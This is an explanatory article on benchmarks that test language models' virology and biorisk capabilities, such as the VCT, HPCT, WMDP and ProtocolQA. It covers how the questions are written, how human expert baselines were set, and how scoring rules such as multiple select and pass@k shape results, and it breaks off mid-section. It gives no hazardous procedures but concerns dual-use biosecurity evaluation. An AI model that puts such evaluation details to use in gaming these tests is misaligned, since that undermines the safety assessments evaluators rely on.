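# Expert Virology Benchmarks for Language Models and the Problem of Benchmark Ceilings

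## What is a virology benchmark, and why test language models on virology?

A virology benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks about work with viruses, with an answer key or marking scheme for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside evaluators test large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, on these benchmarks to judge how much a model could help someone who works with viruses, including someone who means harm. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 expert-written questions on troubleshooting virology laboratory work.

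A benchmark gives every model the same items and applies the same marking rules, so an evaluator can repeat the test and compare models with each other or with human specialists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes benchmarks from red-teaming and controlled studies. In red-teaming, people probe a model in open-ended conversation and adapt as they go. In a controlled study, one group attempts a task with the model and another with ordinary resources such as internet search, and the difference between their results is the model's uplift. Benchmarks are common partly because they usually run automatically. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of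 Google DeepMind's.

### Why virology

Research is dual-use, roughly as *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* defines the term, when the same work can serve peaceful purposes or be misused for warfare and terrorism. Virology is a standard example, since the skills that speed up work on vaccines and antivirals could also help someone misuse a virus. Most of biology poses little risk of this kind. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 prompts for testing which requests a model refuses, arranges biological content on a spectrum from a very narrow group of high-risk topics to a broad range of harmless and useful knowledge.

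The VCT is hard to place on such a spectrum. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that the organisation judged too hazardous. The test covers the remaining standard methods, which laboratories use every day for good ends. A high VCT score indicates competence at troubleshooting, which applies to benign and worrying methods alike, so, as SecureBio points out, the score does not in itself measure hazard.

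Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons why developers of general-purpose language models single out biology: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper materials and standard equipment have lowered some of the practical barriers. It also argues that, unlike a search engine, a model can respond to a difficulty while the person is still stuck on it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* challenges the argument that barriers are falling, identifying five "myths" in the policy story that biology keeps getting easier and therefore more open to misuse.

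### Textbook knowledge, troubleshooting and manual skill

A student can learn from a textbook what a technique is for and how it is supposed to work. When it doesn't work, troubleshooting means examining an ambiguous result, often an image, deciding what probably went wrong, and choosing what to do next. Manual skill is the ability to carry out the steps by hand. Even measuring out small amounts of liquid takes practice, and Olvera reports in *Tacit Knowledge* that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to get it right.

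Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn by doing. The term covers parts of both troubleshooting and manual skill, which causes much confusion. Anthropic uses it for technical skills that are hard to put into words, but also for received wisdom missing from written protocols, which a colleague can pass on in a sentence. SecureBio locates much of this received wisdom in lab meetings and hallway conversations, and suggests that models have pieced some of it together from papers, online forums and patents. A written question can test for received wisdom, but not for what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, which comes with physical practice. The claim that the VCT tests tacit knowledge is therefore fair only if it means unwritten advice.

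Experts disagree about how much the missing part matters. Olvera argues that biology is learned by apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences, and that instructions were never the hard part. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, they argue that foundational skills may be enough for misuse, which would make inexperience a poor safeguard. Both essays rest largely on the judgement of practitioners. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, provides some direct evidence from the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial. The models had often given novices wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill cannot have been the only obstacle.

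### Four item formats

The shortest format is **multiple choice**, with one right answer among a few options. WMDP-Biology, the biology part of the public benchmark Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 1,273 such questions, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes as a proxy for dual-use risk. A computer can mark the answers instantly and unambiguously. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology out of training data, uses the set because the format is standardised, scales well, and suits base models, which have not been trained for conversation. It also acknowledges that the questions do not directly measure a model's biorisk capabilities. Multiple choice shows that a model can recognise a right answer, but not whether it could produce that answer without seeing the options. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average.

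In **multiple select**, the model sees several statements and must choose all the correct ones and no others. Five statements allow 32 possible selections, only one of which is correct, so guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. That makes a correct response much stronger evidence of knowledge. But the format gives no credit for partial knowledge, so a model that misjudges one statement scores zero, just like a model that misjudges them all. The model can also still recognize the correct statements rather than recall them, since they appear in the question.

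A **short free answer** question gives the model no options to choose from. World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, has 96 such questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 describes a rubric with must-have and must-not-have criteria, so an answer can fail for what it includes as well as for what it omits. This format can show that a model retrieves and states the answer by itself. But a person or another model has to judge whether a differently worded answer means the same thing, and the score depends partly on that judgement. A few good sentences are also little evidence that a model can keep a larger piece of work consistent.

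A **long-form task** requires an extended answer or multi-step work, which graders mark in parts. A harmless example is *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a set of 20 drug discovery and genomics tasks built from real laboratory records. It is distinct from LAB-Bench, an older set of multiple-choice biology questions. Each LabBench task provides the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, but withholds the decision. The model must commit to a next step, and 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria determine its score.

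The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A quiz would have measured that knowledge but not the failure to use it, which is the best argument for long tasks. But long tasks are laborious to make, so there tend to be few of them. In this company preprint, with one run per task, the leading model passed 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. Even a long task doesn't test whether a model can carry out the experiment it designs on paper.

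### Why a question set is only a proxy

Causing harm requires much more than the ability to answer questions. *Anthrax revisited* lists motive, intention, material resources, technological infrastructure and access to information as requirements, alongside explicit and tacit knowledge. A virology benchmark tests some of that knowledge. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* notes that the success of weapons programmes has also depended on social circumstances, institutional memory and luck.

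Coverage is uneven even among the topics a written test could assess. Most biological evaluations concern the design and production of a pathogen in a laboratory, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, while the operational side of an attack is less well understood. These tests also don't measure motive. Although the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, biological attacks remain extremely rare. The worry is that AI might give the skill to the few people who already have the motive.

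A low score is therefore stronger evidence about risk than a high one. If the tested knowledge is necessary for harm, a model that lacks it offers little help, so Ho and Berg treat a low score as a good sign. They call a high score "highly ambiguous" because the person using the model may still lack the equipment or hands-on skill. But a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. If it refused the questions, the score reflects its refusals more than its knowledge, so evaluators like to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

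Sceptics put great weight on the physical bottlenecks. Ho and Berg accept part of the objection but note the reply that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded in June 2025 that existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs, but that nobody could rule it out. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that alone does not close the gap between benchmark scores and real-world outcomes. That gap is still the main theme of the review that Turner (2026) announced in September in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

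### Who builds the tests, and why the items stay private

The field is small and closely connected. The AI Safety Fund, which works with the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the VCT, so part of the AI industry helped pay for a test of its own products. *SecureBio*, a third-party page about Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, credits SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the firm Signature Science with the long-form virology tasks in that assessment. Deloitte also graded the written plans in one of Anthropic's uplift trials, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

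Developers run many of the tests themselves, which Ho and Berg see as a conflict of interest because a worrying result brings a company extra work and restrictions. Outside evaluators reduce that problem but depend on the company for access. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the evaluators access to its model on 26 October, three weeks before release, and supplied one variant without biological safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government institutes, also test models before release. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has drafted guidance on running benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

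Most of these organisations keep their questions private, partly because a good question about a dangerous subject can itself be informative. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) weighs openness against information hazards, where the content could help someone do harm, and attention hazards, where publicity directs people towards it. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the VCT's questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. A related set of about 1,000 prompts on bacteria had to wait for an information-hazard review. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two of its 107 items as examples and describes restricted access as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

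The other reason applies to benchmarks on any subject. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its answer can end up in the next model's training data, and the score then partly measures memory. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme of blind tests to prevent this, though the first tests are for models that process images as well as text.

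When a benchmark is kept secret, readers cannot check its answer key. Developers also leave out information that is hard to justify withholding on safety grounds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a checklist of what such a report should contain. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 8 of the 22 applicable criteria for its long-form biological questions. Ho and Berg complain that even harmless details, such as the range of possible scores, are missing. SecureBio publishes its scores on a dashboard but keeps most of the questions private.

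### What developers do with the scores

The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to test for dangerous biological capabilities and to add safeguards once a model reaches a given level. Developers use test scores to make that decision, usually by setting a pass mark, the score at which they change their judgement of a model's risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic described this as a precaution, because improved results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop biological weapons. A year later, the company released a single model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes a general-use form with safeguards that block high-risk biology, and a restricted-access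 form, Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

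## How is an expert virology test written, and how do virologists score on it?

*SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organisation's year, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. The VCT is SecureBio's flagship test, and the most repeated claim about it is that leading models beat most virologists. How worrying that is depends on how SecureBio wrote the questions, which virologists answered them, and under what rules.

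### Writing the questions

SecureBio looked for virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and those it found averaged just under six years. It recruited by email and in person at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where staff found the project easier to explain. Sixty-eight people contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an article from the Center for AI Safety, which also worked on the project, puts the number of virologists at 57. Neither source explains the difference, but the lower figure may leave out people whose questions SecureBio later dropped.

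Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio recommends the multiple-select format, with four to ten statements per question. Ho and Berg note that the same scenarios also work as ordinary multiple choice or as open questions with a marking rubric, and that both are easier for models. A VCT score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format was used.

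Other virologists reviewed and edited every question, and neither writer nor reviewer knew who the other was. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, which is weaker evidence than a measured result but about as reliable as laboratory advice usually is.

SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions with a web search and discarded any they could answer. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* calls the surviving questions "Google-proof". The reasoning is that a model adds little if a search engine already gives the answer. But the filter also removes many of the easier questions, which lowers the scores of experts as well as novices, and it makes internet access less useful to anyone who takes the test.

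Review, editing and the search filter removed more than a third of the submitted questions, leaving 322. Of these, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the images as original micrographs and photographs. Original images give a search engine little to match, and interpreting them is a large part of real troubleshooting. A model that cannot process images can attempt less than a third of the test.

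Some later evidence suggests that the search filter worked. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 60 of the questions to people with degrees in subjects like English, psychology and film. These novices could use the internet but not a language model, had up to 90 minutes per question, and scored 5.1%. The check is useful but not independent, since several of the researchers work at SecureBio, and the figure rests on a handful of correct answers.

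Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, explains that SecureBio tries to make each evaluation measure one specific capability, then combines several to cover a route to misuse. The VCT is deliberately narrow and measures the advice given in a single response to one question. A real conversation about a failed experiment goes back and forth, and Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, considers the lack of follow-up a limitation.

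The VCT's questions are private, but developers can run them on their own models. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on dangerous-capability tests, quotes Anthropic's description of the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Because the questions are shared, different companies' VCT scores are more comparable than their scores on tests that each company writes for itself, provided the companies use the same format and version.

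### A smaller second version

The version of the test now matters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the American company's first open-weight model, describes VCT-V2, a release dated 24 July 2026 with 279 questions, of which 172 need images and 107 do not.

SecureBio has therefore removed at least 43 questions. The number of questions with images fell by 49, but the number of text-only questions rose by six, so SecureBio either wrote some new text-only questions or found that some of the old ones did not need their images.

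Reflection AI does not explain why the questions were removed, and SecureBio does not appear to have published a reason. SecureBio's account of the original test mentions a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. Removing questions like those would be an obvious fix, but that is a guess, and it would not by itself explain why such a large share of the removed questions had pictures.

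A 2025 score on 322 questions and a late-2026 score on VCT-V2 come from different tests. Reflection AI ran only the 107 text-only questions and warns readers not to treat its result as a score on the full benchmark. Ho and Berg point out that, in older documents, Google DeepMind sometimes reported the VCT under its earlier name, VMQA.

### How the virologists took it

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen virologists supplied the expert baseline. SecureBio gave each of them questions from the areas in which they considered themselves expert. AI Frontiers explains that nobody received a question they had helped write or review. This suggests that some of the test-takers had also worked on the questions.

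Zhang and colleagues describe how experts took the tests used in their study, including the VCT. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the VCT, states that they could use the internet. The experts answered in the same multiple-select format as the models. Under these conditions, the virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT.

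Hindustan Times calls these people leading experts, while the Center for AI Safety calls them PhD-level virologists. SecureBio's stated minimum for recruits is a year of graduate research, which many doctoral students could meet. The recruits averaged nearly six years, so most were probably well over the minimum, but "working virologists" is a safer description than "leading experts".

The test became famous for the finding that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from spring 2025, "outperformed 94% of virologists". o3 scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark, but the 94% comes from separate comparisons with each expert. In each one, SecureBio compared the two scores on only the questions that expert had answered, and o3 usually scored higher. This method is fair because the model can't gain or lose from being tested on easier or harder questions than the expert.

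The 94% figure also appears to come from a small sample. The percentages that SecureBio and AI Frontiers published for various models include 53, 67, 75, 81, 89 and 94, and each matches a whole number of people out of 36. So 94% most likely means 34 of 36 virologists, although AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile, which doesn't quite fit. If those 36 were a random sample of the profession, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 82% to 98%. But they were volunteers whom SecureBio met at a conference or wrote to, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the direction of any bias is unknown.

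In that percentage, a virologist who lost to o3 by one question also counts the same as one who lost by ten. The virologists' scores varied widely around their mean of 22.1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the full test and placed in the 75th percentile, so about nine of the virologists matched or beat it on questions in their own specialties.

### Why did specialists score so low?

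Specialists with internet access got almost four in five questions in their own fields wrong, which surprised even SecureBio. There are several possible explanations, and they affect the comparison with models differently.

Images are not the main reason experts score low. Reflection AI gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT-V2, about the same as the original average on the mixed set. A blurred photograph on a screen might be harder to judge than cells under one's own microscope, but if images had caused most of the failures, the text-only score should be much higher. The comparison is not clean, because Reflection AI doesn't say whether new experts answered the revised questions or SecureBio recalculated the old results.

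SecureBio selected the questions to be hard, but training in virology does help people answer them. Experts scored about four times as high as the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, in a third of the time or less. Part of that gap comes from the search filter, which kept only questions that non-experts had failed, but the filter doesn't help experts answer correctly.

Wrong or disputed answer keys could explain some of the failures. Ho and Berg describe the problems as so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus, but they think it implausible, given the review process, that close to half the answers are wrong. A rough calculation supports them. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%. If the key were wrong every time the best model disagreed with it, 39% of the answers would be wrong. Even if the virologists had earned all their marks on the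 other 61% of questions, they would have scored only about 36% on those. The models may have matched a few wrong answers in the key by learning the same mistaken consensus, but it would take many such matches to raise the virologists' score much.

The scoring rule probably lowers virologists' scores a great deal. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly three times out of four, with independent errors, would get the whole question right only 24% of the time. That expert would be a helpful colleague but would score close to the virologists' average of 22.1% on the VCT. The format may have a similar effect in SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which uses it for routine laboratory knowledge. Biologists there answered questions matched to their expertise, and the reference score is still only 33%, though those questions are also meant to be difficult, so the format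 doesn't fully explain the low score. The 22.1% therefore doesn't measure how often a virologist gives good advice.

The evidence cannot rule out the remaining explanations, time and effort. Half an hour is short for a problem that might occupy a laboratory for a week. Zhang and colleagues found that novices without a language model barely improved as they spent longer on the questions, but novices don't know what to look for, and a virologist with more time might do much better. Effort is even harder to judge from a score. In the novice study, most participants who answered the written questions received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason not to cheat, but it also gave participants less reason to try hard.

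Time and effort deserve more attention than the other explanations because they affect only the humans. Strict scoring and faulty answer keys lower everyone's score, so they cannot easily explain why a model beat virologists on the same questions, but fatigue or haste among the experts can. The claim that o3 gave better answers than most of these virologists, on these questions and under these rules, seems well supported. The claim that it knew more virology than they did goes further, and nobody has tested it by giving the experts a day per question and a good incentive to do well.

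### Individuals and teams

SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key records what several virologists agreed on, which a single virologist often misses, while a model trained on papers and forum posts from the whole field has in effect absorbed the opinions of many. If that is right, several virologists working together should score far better than one.

The only figure for how teams of virologists score is second-hand. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models, at 55% to 61%, are on a par with teams of top virologists. It doesn't report how many teams there were, how they were chosen, which questions they received or how long they had. If the figure is accurate, people working in teams can score about two and a half times the individual average. That would fit SecureBio's explanation well and would be further evidence that most of the answer keys are sound. But the teams' higher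 score could also be explained by their having had more time.

Whether to compare a model with individual virologists or with teams depends partly on the question being asked. Virologists rarely troubleshoot alone. In his account of the test, the SecureBio virologist who wrote it recalls taking pictures and notebook pages to several colleagues during his doctorate, and says that the VCT simulates this experience. But participants in the baseline could not consult colleagues, so it measures virologists without the resource they most depend on. If the worry is about someone working alone with nobody to ask, a lone expert with a search engine is a reasonable comparison. A claim that a model can replace a good laboratory's collective experience would need the team figure, with its conditions properly described.

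*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological evaluations. For a human baseline, it requires the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, the resources available to them, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. The VCT's individual baseline meets much of this standard, though the details are spread across several places, while the team figure, as reported, meets almost none of it.

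Under STREAM, developers should also justify using a human figure that is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's score. SecureBio's reference scores mix means and medians. The VCT's 22.1% is a mean. Reflection AI reports SecureBio as saying that 31% exceeds the median expert on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and that 14% exceeds the mean expert score on World Class Bio. With a few dozen people and a wide spread of scores, the mean and median can differ by several points, so "beats the expert baseline" can mean slightly different things on different tests.

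Developers' reports rarely go into such detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which used STREAM as its checklist, concluded that companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other's best practices. A more basic problem is that nearly everything known about the VCT baseline comes from the organisations that built or funded the test, or from studies they took part in. No independent group appears to have repeated the baseline.

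### Other ways to write a test

Expert level corresponds to a score of 79% on one biology test and 22% on another, mostly because the tests are designed so differently.

| Test | Format | Where the questions come from | Expert reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Multiple select, many with images | Virologists' own laboratory problems | 22.1% (mean) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple select, text only | Specialists' practical knowledge of selected human pathogens | 31% (above the median) |
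| WMDP | Multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge in textbook style | 60% |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | Public protocols with an error added | 79% (mean) |

WMDP, by contrast, was built to support research on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. Unlearning researchers need to check quickly whether a model still has a body of knowledge after an intervention, and thousands of short multiple-choice questions work well for that. The questions don't need to resemble laboratory work, and Ho and Berg find that many of them read like a science quiz. AI Frontiers makes the milder point that WMDP concentrates on theory, which leaves open whether a model with a high score could help with practical work.

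ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse that covers many research-assistant tasks, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, and working with DNA sequences. In each ProtocolQA question, the model has to find an error planted in a published protocol. This seems close to troubleshooting, and the expert average of 79% shows that biologists find it manageable. OpenAI uses its own open-ended version, so its ProtocolQA results aren't directly comparable with that 79%.

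In a review published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg judge the VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than either of these. They argue that it is unclear whether ProtocolQA's planted errors resemble the mistakes people actually make. They add that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol, which is public, and that LAB-Bench was designed to measure usefulness in biology generally, not dangerous capabilities. The VCT does better on each count, because its problems come from real experiments that went wrong, searching rarely solves them, and the methods have dual-use potential.

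This argument is persuasive, though several people at SecureBio commented on a draft of the paper, and it leaves out one advantage of the older design. The ProtocolQA question writers know what the error is because they planted it, so an answer can be wrong only if the original protocol had another fault or the altered step turns out to be harmless. The VCT has no planted error to confirm its answers. Its realism comes from ambiguous situations that require judgement, and experienced people disagree about those, so the answer key becomes less certain as the test gets closer to real troubleshooting. This mattered little while models scored well below the experts, but it matters more as models improve, because it gets harder to tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

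Ho and Berg find it especially concerning when a model beats experts on the VCT, because the test is difficult and focuses on practical work. But they, too, don't treat the results as proof of danger, and they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test in which the model picks from a list.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) keeps the VCT's format but is closer to the misuse that evaluators worry about. SecureBio chose the VCT's questions by method and left out the most hazardous material, while the HPCT concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential as weapons. Reflection AI describes the July 2026 release as having 100 text-only questions on practical laboratory work and troubleshooting, written and checked by subject specialists. As with the VCT, experts answered questions matched to their own fields.

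Both experts and novices do better on the HPCT than on the VCT. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices without a language model scored 10.4% on a sample of 40 HPCT questions, against about 31% for experts. Experts therefore scored about three times as high as novices, compared with more than four times as high on the VCT, which may mean that a patient search can answer slightly more of the HPCT. The HPCT has no images, so it does not test image interpretation, which is part of the skill in question, but evaluators can test text-only models on the whole set. Its subject matter makes it a more direct test of worrying knowledge than the VCT. Mueller and Donoughe list it among SecureBio's non-public benchmarks, so it is also harder for outsiders to check.

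## How are long answers graded, and how much does the scoring rule matter?

The marking scheme for long answers determines how much credit a partly correct answer earns, how many attempts the model gets, and how refusals are scored. These choices can change a model's score by tens of points even when its knowledge stays the same.

### Anthropic's long-form virology tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two long-form virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Each task concerns a different virus and has a design part and a laboratory-protocol part. The model works as an agent, taking many steps and using software tools instead of replying once. To succeed, it must complete every subtask accurately. Anthropic treats a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a warning.

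The strict rule makes practical sense because one serious mistake can ruin an experiment, however good the other steps are. Partial credit can hide such a mistake. In an Anthropic trial where people wrote long plans with or without a model's help, those using Claude Opus 4 earned 63% of the marks on average, yet every participant made at least one critical error. But the strict rule is harsher than real life, where people notice that something has failed and try again.

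Anthropic reports scores like 0.83 on an all-or-nothing task. A single attempt can only score 0 or 1, so Anthropic must give partial credit somewhere, or combine several attempts or several versions of the task. It doesn't explain which, and that makes the published scores harder to interpret than the rule suggests.

A combined score also doesn't show which part of the task the model improved on. Anthropic attributes the gains from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4 mainly to the design part. The protocol part is closer to the practical advice that the VCT tests, so a reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that Claude Opus 4 was much better at giving such advice.

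### OpenAI's free-answer sets

OpenAI relies more on written questions. It built a set of long-form biological risk questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), each question has a detailed rubric, and a language model grades the answers.

In the system card for o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI had earlier compared models' answers to long-form questions with an expert baseline on accuracy, understanding and ease of execution. Markers have a lot of discretion in judging such broad qualities, and may give a fluent answer a high score even if it misses something essential. A rubric lists what the answer must contain, which makes marking cheaper and easier to repeat, but a good solution can fail if the rubric's writer didn't think of it.

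OpenAI also uses shorter free answers to test troubleshooting. To make ProtocolQA Open-Ended, it removed the answer options from 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that each question describes the laboratory result when a protocol with a planted error is followed, and asks how to fix the protocol. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test for comparison.

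Removing the options seems to have made the questions much harder. Experts averaged 79% on the original multiple-choice version, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports an expert consensus score of 54% on the open version, and every OpenAI model in the comparison scored below that. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 90.7% on the multiple-choice version, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model. OpenAI's 108 questions may not be typical of the full set, and the models come from different companies, but the gap of more than 36 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and the OpenAI models is hard to explain without the change of format.

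A consensus score can also be much higher than a typical expert's score. On a multiple-choice set about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, also built with Gryphon, OpenAI reported a median expert score of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. A model at 70% would score higher than most individual experts but lower than the consensus. An outside critique, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, adds that outsiders can't judge exactly how hard that set is without example questions.

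OpenAI also drew questions from scientists' own work to avoid public protocols that models may have seen in training. The o1 system card describes 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had faced in their careers. For TroubleshootingBench, a later and larger set, scientists wrote out protocols they had personally used, and they had to change at least several steps if a protocol came from a publication. They wrote three questions per protocol, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused.

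After independent expert review, TroubleshootingBench had 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative mark. The three questions on each protocol share a good deal of material, so they provide less independent evidence than 156 unrelated questions would. For both ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI does not state in its card whether people or a model grade the answers, which matters for judging how reliable the scores are.

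### Deloitte's 33 questions

Anthropic has also used a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, written by Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience. External experts marked the models' answers by hand, with a separate rubric for each question. In the summer of 2024, three groups provided comparison scores: novices with science or engineering degrees, intermediates with degrees in the relevant fields, and experts with doctorates in those fields.

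Anthropic's threshold required a model to match or exceed expert performance on at least 27 of 33 questions, or more than 80%. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered 17 questions better than the experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each done so on 18.

Claude Opus 4's score of 17 out of 33 counts the questions on which it beat the experts, so it didn't necessarily get the other 16 wrong. Anthropic calls the score "well below the threshold of concern", but a model exactly as good as the experts would score about the same if ties were rare, because it would win about half the time. Ties complicate the comparison further, because the threshold counts questions on which the model matched the experts, while the published result counts only those on which it did better.

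With only 33 questions, chance can change a score considerably. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Claude Opus 4's score of 17 of 33, it is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 34% to 69%. The mark of 27 of 33 is 82%, far outside that range, so 33 questions are enough to show that Claude Opus 4 was below the mark.

The gap between 17 and 18 is a single question, or 3 points, which is too small to show which of these models knew more. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points, and one model would have to win on about eight more questions than the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Because the models answered the same questions, a paired comparison could detect a somewhat smaller gap, but not a gap of one question. Detecting a 3-point difference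 between independent scores would take around 2,000 questions.

The calculation assumes perfect marking, but Anthropic considers the set to have "low scoring reliability due to human grading". If a second panel marked the same answers and reversed one verdict in ten at random, a score would typically shift by one or two questions, which is more than the difference between these models. Random errors like that would be very unlikely to raise a score from 17 to 27. A panel that consistently disliked the models' style of answer would be a bigger problem, because its errors would all lower the models' scores instead of cancelling out.

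Anthropic still listed the set among its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 but gave no result. It no longer lists the set in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says there that it dropped tests that had saturated during the testing of Opus 4.5, but it doesn't say whether this set was one of them.

### What all-or-nothing marking does to a score

Multiple-select scoring is as strict as scoring a task in which every subtask must be right. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it correctly answers a question with m statements with probability q^m. The table gives the results for questions with five statements.

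| Accuracy on each statement | Chance of getting the whole question right |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Under strict scoring, a model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy on individual statements gains 18 points on the test. Turning small differences in accuracy into large differences in score makes it easier to separate strong models, but strict scoring also makes both strong models and virologists look weaker than they are.

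The number of statements in a question also affects scores. A model that is 90% accurate on each statement would get 66% of the VCT's four-statement questions right but only 35% of its ten-statement ones, so two question sets of equal scientific difficulty could produce very different scores.

Real errors are not independent, though. A model that misreads a photograph will probably misjudge several statements about it, so its errors fall in fewer questions and lower the score less than independent errors would. In the extreme case, if the model gets either all five statements right or all five wrong, 90% accuracy on statements gives 90% on questions. The 59% figure is for independent errors, so a real model with the same accuracy on statements would probably score somewhat higher.

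The scoring rule may also explain an inconsistency in OpenAI's documents. In August 2025, the gpt-oss model card gave an average human baseline of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. In May 2026, the GPT-5.5 Instant card described the question set in the same words but gave 22.1%, the figure SecureBio obtained with multiple-select scoring. The 40% might come from an easier format or an earlier group of experts, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change. A model that scored 35% would be below the first baseline and well above the second.

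### One attempt or the best of five

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at the same task. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 22.5% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 92% chance in ten.

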